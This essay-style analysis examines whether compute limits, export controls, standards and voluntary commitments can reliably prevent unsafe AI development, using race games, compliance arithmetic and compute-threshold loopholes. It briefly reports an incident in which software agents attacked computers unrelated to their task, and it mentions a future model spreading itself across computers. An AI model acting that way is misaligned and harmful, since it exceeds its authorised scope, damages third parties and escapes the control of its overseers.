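# Can compute limits and industry standards reliably prevent unsafe AI development?

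## What are soft governance methods, and what would make them reliable?

Soft governance of artificial intelligence is the attempt to prevent unsafe AI development by limiting developers' access to computing power, writing standards for them and securing promises from them. It stops short of a general ban backed by inspectors and force. Unsafe AI development means training or using a highly capable AI system without safeguards that match the harm it could do.

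Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and specialised chips supply most of it. Governments limit access to it mainly through export controls, which require a licence before listed goods may go to certain countries or users. Industry standards are voluntary guides to good practice, for instance on how to assess a system's risks. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers also make promises of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them jointly promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which compiled these counts, found that most such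 efforts were still voluntary and that evidence of their real-world effect was limited.

Lawyers call standards and promises of this kind soft law. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as instruments that set substantive expectations which government cannot directly enforce. Its main weakness, he wrote, is that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not. He still expected soft law to fill most of the gap, because AI was developing faster than any traditional regulator could follow. So far that looks right. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that a third of the provisions in those jurisdictions' AI rules were unenforceable recommendations, while a quarter were requirements. The United States took a similar approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which rules out compulsory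 licensing. Under the order, companies may give the federal government an unreleased model to assess up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it (Liu, 2026, *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*).

"Soft" describes these methods only loosely. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), a paper on auditing under the EU's draft AI law, uses "soft governance" for flexible, non-binding measures and "hard governance" for legal obligations. Export controls are hard by that definition, since anyone who wilfully breaks them faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*. They still belong with the voluntary tools because they restrict an input to AI development but do not forbid anyone to build a dangerous system, and no inspector checks the safety of what a licensed buyer trains. They also do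 not limit what a company can train on chips it already has, or what a country can train on chips it makes itself.

### Why compute attracts regulators

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares these four as targets for regulation and rates compute high on every property it considers.

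| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Countable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Compute is detectable because it is big. Even in 2024, a leading AI system needed tens of thousands of chips, in a building that could cover several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and because two people cannot use the same computing power at once. Data and algorithms have neither feature. Once someone has downloaded a paper or a dataset, copying it again costs almost nothing, and withdrawing the original changes little. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the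 RSA encryption algorithm.

Chips are also easy to count, and very few firms make them. TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and on fast memory from three suppliers. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research organisation that tracks the industry. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

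These measures make the hardware visible, but not how it is used. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some data centres could sit underground or inside other industrial sites. Even when a data centre is visible, a satellite picture does not show which models its owner trains there, so someone has to report what the machines are doing.

A limit on compute can also stop an actor from training a leading model while doing very little to stop the same actor from running a copy. In training, a model adjusts its internal parameters over vast amounts of data, and this is where a developer must gather the most computing power for a single job. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less per copy, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' 2024 estimate. Serving millions of users, however, takes more compute in total than training does. The finished model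 is a file that someone can publish or steal. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for oversight of development, since a regulator who waits until deployment will never find all the copies.

Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, on decimal numbers. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take about 1,700 years to do this, and 20,000 such chips would take a month. Some laws now use a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which legal duties begin.

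Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because peak speed is an imperfect guide to performance on real work.

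Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1.0 million at Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. A million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a regulator could also question the cloud companies.

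### Who might avoid the rules

A governance method that works on one kind of actor may be useless against another. The three kinds that matter here are governments, companies and small private actors.

Governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important. A government that slows its own developers risks falling behind a rival that does not, so it can gain by staying out of an agreement, or by joining and quietly making exceptions. It also has means that nobody else has, including spies, public money and the power to rewrite its own laws.

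Companies that skip precautions mostly gain time. A developer that holds back a model for more testing can lose customers to a less careful competitor, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who never bought the product. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure and note that firms can also avoid strict rules by moving to a country with laxer ones.

Small private actors, from hobbyists and start-ups to criminal groups, cannot pay for a frontier training run. They stand to gain from using a capable model without its safeguards, and they can do that with a copy somebody else trained. Most of them never signed a commitment. Criminals in particular are hard to monitor and have less to fear from legal penalties, so Marchant's complaint about soft law applies most strongly to them.

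### What reliability would require

A rule is useful only if its content is sound. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, written in favour of regulating chips, conceded that such a regime "is only as good as the standards it enforces". Once a sound rule exists, its reliability depends on coverage, compliance and duration.

Coverage is the share of capable actors a rule applies to, and compliance is how dependably those actors follow it. The two can conflict, because a stricter rule gives more actors a reason to stay out. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argued, in discussing the Kyoto Protocol, that tighter emission limits would not help unless a new treaty enforced participation as well as compliance. In AI, measuring coverage by hardware can overstate it. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* index, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United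 States and about 10% is in China. An American rule could therefore cover most of the world's compute but miss every Chinese developer.

Duration is the difficult requirement, because more actors become able to break a fixed rule as computing gets cheaper. Computation per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, so in five years the hardware for a given training run costs roughly a quarter as much, even without better algorithms.

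Even when each actor is likely to comply, the chance that all of them comply for several years can be low. If there are ten capable actors, all covered, and each complies in any given year with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all ten comply is about 0.60 for one year (0.95^10) and about 0.08 for five years running (0.95^50). The 0.95 is an assumption; nobody has measured such a rate. With twenty actors, the one-year chance drops to 0.36. For a 90% chance that all ten actors comply for five years, each would have to comply with probability 0.998 a year, which very few human institutions manage without someone checking.

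The calculation assumes that every actor has the same chance of complying each year, regardless of what the others do or what it did before. But real actors share circumstances. If one common cause, such as a political crisis, governed all ten decisions, they would comply or defect together, and the chance of a clean year would be 0.95. If breaches never coincided, it would be 0.50. A company that keeps its word this year will also probably keep it next year, which lifts the five-year figure well above 0.08. Differences in reliability between actors lower the chance of a clean year. Nine actors at 0.99 and one at 0.59 still average 0.95, but their chance of a clean year is 0.54, and nearly all of the danger comes from the one at 0.59.

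The most important omission is probably imitation. Developers and governments watch each other, and a breach by one gives the rest a reason to stop complying. If 0.95 is the chance that an actor complies while everyone else is complying, imitation doesn't change the 0.08, but the first breach may lead to several more.

How much a single breach matters depends on the harm. Some harms add up across many sources, as greenhouse gas emissions do, so Monaco can ignore a climate treaty with almost no effect on global temperature. Polio eradication is different, because one country that fails to contain the virus can undo the work of all the others. AI presents both kinds of harm. If nine developers in ten stop their models from writing scam messages, there will probably be fewer scams, though perhaps not nine-tenths fewer, because fraudsters will move to the tenth developer's models. A model that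 helps someone design a new pathogen is closer to the polio case. Sastry and colleagues note that such designs could spread very widely from a single use, and that a future model might spread itself from computer to computer. Against harms of that sort, 90% compliance may give very little protection, so 0.08 is the more relevant figure.

Even then, 0.08 is only the chance of prevention, meaning that no covered actor builds or uses an unsafe system in breach of the rule for five years. Delay is a weaker result but easier to achieve. In the same example, a first breach has a 40% chance of occurring each year, so it comes on average in the third year, though more likely than not within the first two. If everyone would otherwise have gone ahead immediately, that delay is a real gain, provided somebody uses the time to improve safeguards. A third possible result is visibility, meaning that outsiders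 learn who is training what, and how large the system is, whether or not anyone stops it. A reporting duty can achieve this without affecting development. It may still be worth having, since a government cannot penalise a breach it never hears about, and rivals who can see that nobody has defected have less reason to defect first.

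## Why do actors look for loopholes, and when does it pay to comply?

The last section's example assumed 95% compliance, but real compliance depends on how well the rule is written and what actors can gain by ignoring it. A rule that targets the wrong thing can fail even when everyone obeys it. High compliance costs can also cause a well-targeted rule to fail.

### Satisfying the measure and missing the purpose

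Regulators cannot measure danger directly, so they have to base rules on something an inspector can check, such as the compute used in a training run or the existence of a test report, in the hope that it rises and falls with the danger. A proxy failure occurs when an actor satisfies the measure but the harm remains. For example, from 1696 England taxed houses by their number of windows, as a rough guide to the owner's wealth. Some owners bricked up windows, which cut their tax without making them any poorer.

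A measure may track danger well until a rule gives people a reason to distort it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that governments have capped training compute and asks what evidence should let them raise the cap. Ideally, the condition would be accurate, meaning that it captures whether the risk has fallen, and verifiable, meaning that nobody can dispute whether developers have met it. Finke argues that more accurate conditions are generally harder to verify. Anyone can verify that an expiry date has passed, but the date doesn't measure risk. Requiring enough progress in safety research would address the risk, but two governments could argue for years about whether there had been enough. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty contains, regardless of its intent. This is only a prediction,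 but the incentive is clear. The cap is itself a proxy, since better data and algorithms would keep improving AI systems trained under it.

Regulatory arbitrage is a related response, in which an actor rearranges its business so that a lighter rule or no rule applies, while the activity stays much the same. It might move to a country with laxer rules or shift work into a legal category with fewer duties. This need not break the law, so an inspector could report full compliance with a rule that no longer protects anybody, and heavier fines would change nothing because there would be no breach to fine.

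Rule-makers often choose a poor measure because they cannot observe the better one. In a 2026 column for The New Indian Express, the policy analyst Aditya Sinha points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. He sees the same problem in proposals to limit how fast AI systems improve their successors, since satellite images of a data centre would not show this.

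### A race between two developers

Even a rule without loopholes has to overcome the market failure that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which a developer bears the cost of its own care while others share the benefit. This creates a collective action problem, because developers would all be better off if they all took care, but each can gain by leaving it to others.

A small game with invented numbers shows how this works. Two equally able developers race to build the same powerful system. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time. The chance of disaster is 5% if the winner was careful and 30% if it was fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100 if there is no disaster. If there is one, each developer loses D, whoever caused it.

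When a fast developer, A, competes against a careful one, B, A wins 90% of the time and 70% of those wins end safely, so its expected prize is 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63. B's wins end in disaster 5% of the time, so the total chance of disaster is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.275. The other rows use the same calculation.

| A's choice | B's choice | A wins | Disaster | A's expected payoff | Payoff if D = 50 |
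|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50% | 5% | 47.5 − 0.05D | 45.00 |
| Fast | Careful | 90% | 27.5% | 63 − 0.275D | 49.25 |
| Careful | Fast | 10% | 27.5% | 9.5 − 0.275D | −4.25 |
| Fast | Fast | 50% | 30% | 35 − 0.30D | 20.00 |

If A expects B to be careful, A does better by being careful when 47.5 − 0.05D is greater than 63 − 0.275D, which simplifies to 0.225D > 15.5, or D above about 69. If A expects B to be fast, A does better by being careful when 9.5 − 0.275D is greater than 35 − 0.30D, which simplifies to 0.025D > 25.5, or D above 1,020.

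Below 69, each developer does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast, although both would do better if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Between 69 and 1,020, each developer wants to be careful only if it expects the other to be, which is called a stag hunt or assurance game. Above 1,020, each does better by being careful, whatever its rival does.

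The middle range is so wide because A's restraint reduces the chance of disaster very little when B is fast. B will probably win anyway, so the chance falls only from 30% to 27.5%. When B is careful, A's restraint cuts the chance from 27.5% to 5%.

Inside that range, the outcome depends on what each developer expects its rival to do. At a D of 100, a developer needs to be at least 77% sure that its rival will be careful before being careful is the better choice. At a D of 500, it needs to be only 12% sure. A bad outcome can persist even when everyone recognizes it as bad. At a D of 200, two fast developers each expect to lose 25, while two careful ones would each expect to gain 37.5. But if only one of the fast developers slows down, its expected loss grows to 45.5.

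The exact thresholds deserve little weight because they change with the assumptions. If a fast developer beat a careful one 75% of the time instead of 90%, the thresholds would drop to about 27 and 180. If the winner kept its prize even after a disaster, they would rise to about 178 and 1,600. The gap between the thresholds is what matters for soft governance, and in both variants the upper one is still several times the lower one.

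### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose D is 50, so that a racer always does better by going fast. If B is careful, A gets 45 by being careful too and 49.25 by going fast, so being careful leaves A worse off by 4.25. A's care raises B's result from −4.25 to 45, a gain of 49.25. It also makes people outside the race safer, but that benefit isn't counted in A's result.

An expected penalty for going fast, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, can keep A careful. If B is careful, the penalty must exceed 4.25. If B is fast, it must exceed 24.25, because A gets 20 from speed and −4.25 from care. If regulators catch half of all breaches, the fines must exceed 8.5 and 48.5 respectively. If they catch one in ten, the fines must exceed 42.5 and 242.5, and the second is more than twice the prize.

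A penalty between the two levels works only if A trusts B enough. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, the penalty must exceed 24.25 − 20q, so a penalty of 10 is enough only if q is above about 71%. Whether weak rules hold can therefore depend on whether developers already expect each other to comply. The rules can also stop working suddenly, because one visible breach may lower q enough to make the same penalty too small.

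Proxy failure makes this worse. If a developer can go fast and still pass the official test by spending 3 on appearances, going fast costs it 3, however large the nominal fine is. Because 3 is less than 4.25, the developer would go fast even against a rival it trusted completely.

Markets also impose some penalty for unsafe AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build on an AI model and bear some of the costs when it misbehaves. These businesses pay a premium for a safer model, and competition among them generally raises the provider's spending on safety. In the game above, a premium worth 5 to a careful developer would keep two trusting rivals careful. But the premium doesn't account for harm to people who aren't customers. For example, Sinha's column cites a 2026 incident in which software agents built by OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to their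 task.

### What the published models find

The best-known predecessor of this game is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Any number of teams compete, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, and at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

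Suppose the teams are fully hostile and capability varies over as wide a range as safety does. If nobody knows how capable anyone is, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams brings the risk to zero. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk for two hostile teams rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader takes fewer safety precautions when a rival is close behind.

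Enmity and D express the same ratio in different ways. On the scale of the worked game, an enmity of 1 corresponds to a D of zero and an enmity of 0.5 to a D of 100. Armstrong and colleagues deliberately left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to losing. But their set-up also cannot represent bitter rivals who think disaster is far worse than defeat, which is roughly how many people would describe the United States and China.

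Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make that room. Their preprint, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute among others, has two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time and a pausing winner never does. The outcome depends on the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology, and the cost of losing control, which can exceed the value of winning. The preprint identifies four "worlds":

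- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

Harmony, Preemption and Trust match the three ranges of D above. Subversion needs unequal players, so it cannot arise in the worked game, whose players are equal. Under the preprint's formulas, a state in a winner-takes-all race between equally capable states with little uncertainty will match a rival's pause once disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It will pause while its rival keeps racing only once disaster is about 8.9 times as bad. In the worked game, these thresholds are 0.69 and 10.2. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the preprint's thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

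The capability gap matters for chip controls because they are meant to widen it. By the same formulas, a leader that would win 88% of the time if both sides were equally cautious pauses even against a racing laggard once the harm from disaster is about 1.4 times the value of the prize. The laggard, however, keeps racing against a paused leader until the harm reaches 3.6 times the prize, compared with 1.6 times when the two sides are equally capable. Sinha similarly objects to calls to slow American AI while tightening chip controls on China, arguing that the laggard stops when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Sinha is right about the laggard's motives, but Subversion, in which only the laggard races, is still much safer than a mutual race. The laggard wins only 38% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

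Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments see losing control as increasingly harmful, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows concern, but not that any government puts the harm at 1.6 times the prize, let alone 8.9. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it has an interest in the answer.

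The main dispute in this literature is whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma, arguing that a technology powerful enough to justify a race would also make the race extremely dangerous. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a 10% chance of doom is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt (another name for a trust dilemma) if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that a 1% chance is enough if doom is 99 times as bad. An agreement would then depend more on assuring each side that the others will comply than on enforcement.

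*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats the race between two countries as a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from speeding up alone exceeds the shared harm from doing so, and as a coordination game otherwise. Care is never the better choice for a country whatever the other does, because one country's haste is enough to impose the full harm on both.

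So the disagreement is largely about how bad decision-makers believe a disaster would be compared with losing, and game theory cannot settle that. A government that thinks the danger is a hoax will act as if D were near zero, whatever its true value.

### Many players, uncertain prizes and repeated dealings

Real races have more than two entrants, which mostly makes matters worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding firms shifts resources towards speed. Past a critical number, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. A University of Chicago article about the paper, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether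 or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

According to the same paper, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AI's arrival, but when there are few firms it also lowers the risk, because they put part of the extra into safety. Compute limits in such a market could therefore make each firm less safe.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how competition affects the pace and risk of AI development. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much compute goes to capability research would stretch that to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan also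 finds that when one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. Audits that don't limit speed do not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from getting ahead. Gan applies this to the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on pace.

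The prize is also uncertain, which can favor caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. In the worked game, both thresholds shrink in proportion to the prize. If developers valued the prize at 50 instead of 100, the lower threshold would be about 34, and speed would no longer be the best choice against a careful rival at a D of 50.

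Developers that deal with each other repeatedly can punish each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of outrunning safety is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main model. At intermediate risk, racing and a safe joint pace are both stable, and at high risk, joint racing is no longer stable. In one intermediate example, a firm with a head start would earn only about 1.5% less by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, but it still races. The firms can keep to a safe joint pace in that example if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks away.

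That threat works only if firms notice a breach. If new models stay hidden until release, a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival responds, and if the delay is long enough, the joint pace collapses. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have access similar to an employee's. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information raises the danger because the race happens only once, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages a team to cut corners. When play continues, information also lets rivals respond to a breach. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI ends the game, so a firm close to building it has little to fear from later punishment.

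Reputation affects what rivals expect of each other. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, so by their own account they are in the assurance range. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper that quotes them, models a race in which each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race to ruin. Faster detection does not always help here, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second.

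All of these models assume that players calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 172 pairs of people played a repeated race for money. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it increased that player's risk of a setback if they finished first or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafe. The most robust predictor was the opponent's previous move. The odds of playing unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. That analysis was not planned in advance, and chief executives may behave differently from volunteers playing for small sums. Still, it's some evidence that a visible breach by a rival can matter more to people than a larger risk to themselves.

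## Do compute thresholds catch the systems they are meant to catch?

AI law relies on training compute more than on any other proxy for danger. A compute threshold determines which developers have extra legal duties. A company may still train a model far above the threshold, provided it does the testing and reporting that the law requires for models of that size.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which sets out the law as of 27 July 2026. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and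 New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same threshold as the order.

Some models fall between the EU and American thresholds. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, Austria's regulator put the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold but well under the American one.

The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The compute threshold was therefore meant to identify models at the frontier.

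### How to estimate a training run

For most language models, a short formula gives a good approximation of training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the ones in use.

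Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just over the EU threshold. Training it on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the threshold, though the two models would be almost equally capable.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes this method alongside a hardware-based one, which calculates compute from the number of chips, their speed and their running time. A regulator who has both figures can check one against the other.

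Developers choose the size of the model and dataset before training, so they can usually predict whether a run will cross the compute threshold. Under EU law, they are expected to notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing it or learning that they will, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But regulators depend on the developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check reported compute or discover unreported runs.

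There is also some dispute about which compute to count. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, there is no agreed standard, and most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. The EU also counts later training and the compute used to generate artificial training data. If a developer shifts compute from pre-training to these other uses, its total could be much lower under a pre-training measure than under the EU's.

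### A fixed line goes out of date in two ways

The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to be over 10^25 FLOP and none was known to be over 10^26. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gave a median forecast of 165 models over 10^25 and 81 over 10^26 by the end of 2028. One company can own several of these models, but 165 would probably still mean many more companies than the drafters of the thresholds had in mind.

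Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency triples every year, training that took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^25 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, three years later. A developer could then build a model as capable as one the law covered three years earlier, using 27 times less compute than the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. Raising it would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. If frontier training compute grew fivefold each year, a regulator would have to multiply the threshold by 125 over three years to keep it at the frontier, but divide it by 27 to keep it at a constant level of capability. The two resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

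Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than a fixed level of capability, which efficiency gains make increasingly difficult to track. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold for a different reason, to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*.

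### How fast efficiency improves

The threefold rate above is an illustration, but it is close to several measurements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools such estimates, cites a 2024 analysis of 231 language models in which the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked instead at the price of running models, and found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. It then restricted the data to open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed the fall in hardware prices. It attributed the remaining gain, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

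Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where gains in algorithmic efficiency came from. They removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two each, and all of them together saved less than a factor of ten. But switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based, saved more compute the larger the training run was. They extrapolated to a run of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the 2023 trend for notable models but is far below that year's largest runs. At that scale, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. An earlier estimate for the same period was 2.83 times a year.

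If this is right, small developers gain much less than large ones from new algorithms. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold in a decade, less than hardware did. That is reassuring about hobbyists, but a company training at 10^24 FLOP would be below the EU threshold and still easily large enough to get the bigger gains.

The extrapolation is a long one, though, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters. The study also did not test improvements in data or in training after pre-training. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), argues that better data may account for most of the progress. Ho's best guess for all training is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)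 also found a median of about ten by comparing individual models, but the comparisons ranged from 2 to 400, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

The highest estimate here comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. The table shows how much compute 10^25 FLOP of work would require after three years at each rate.

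| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP |
| MIRI | 60× | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

The last row is hard to believe, and a rate that describes the first months of catching up may not last for three years. But even the lowest estimate changes the threshold's effective level by a factor of nine in that time, so the threshold needs regular revision even if regulators don't know the exact rate.

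### Capability that training compute leaves out

A developer can also make a model more capable after training by using more compute each time it runs. The model might reason for longer before answering, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request than usual can reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, could then perform like one trained with 10^26, the American threshold.

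The gains usually level off after that. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, perhaps because it is easier to check which attempt worked. In those fields, using 100,000 to a million times more compute per request can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would use this to stay under a threshold, because every answer would cost more. This is a good objection for a company that serves millions of people. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, one that takes 1,000 times as much compute costs a dollar, which is more than most chatbot businesses could afford. But a dollar is a small expense for someone who wants a single answer to a dangerous question.

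None of the threshold regimes that Ansari (2026) surveys in *Beyond Training* (the EU Act, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary approach) imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if this compute were added to the total, whether a model crossed the threshold would depend on how people use it as well as on the model itself. The same model could be under the threshold for one customer and over it for another, and its developer might not know which customers had put it over.

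Developers have already shifted effort away from pre-training for commercial reasons. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, according to a September 2025 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. GPT-6 "probably won't" repeat this, according to the newsletter's title. The newest flagship model therefore need not be the one with the largest training run, though one case doesn't disprove the link between compute and capability.

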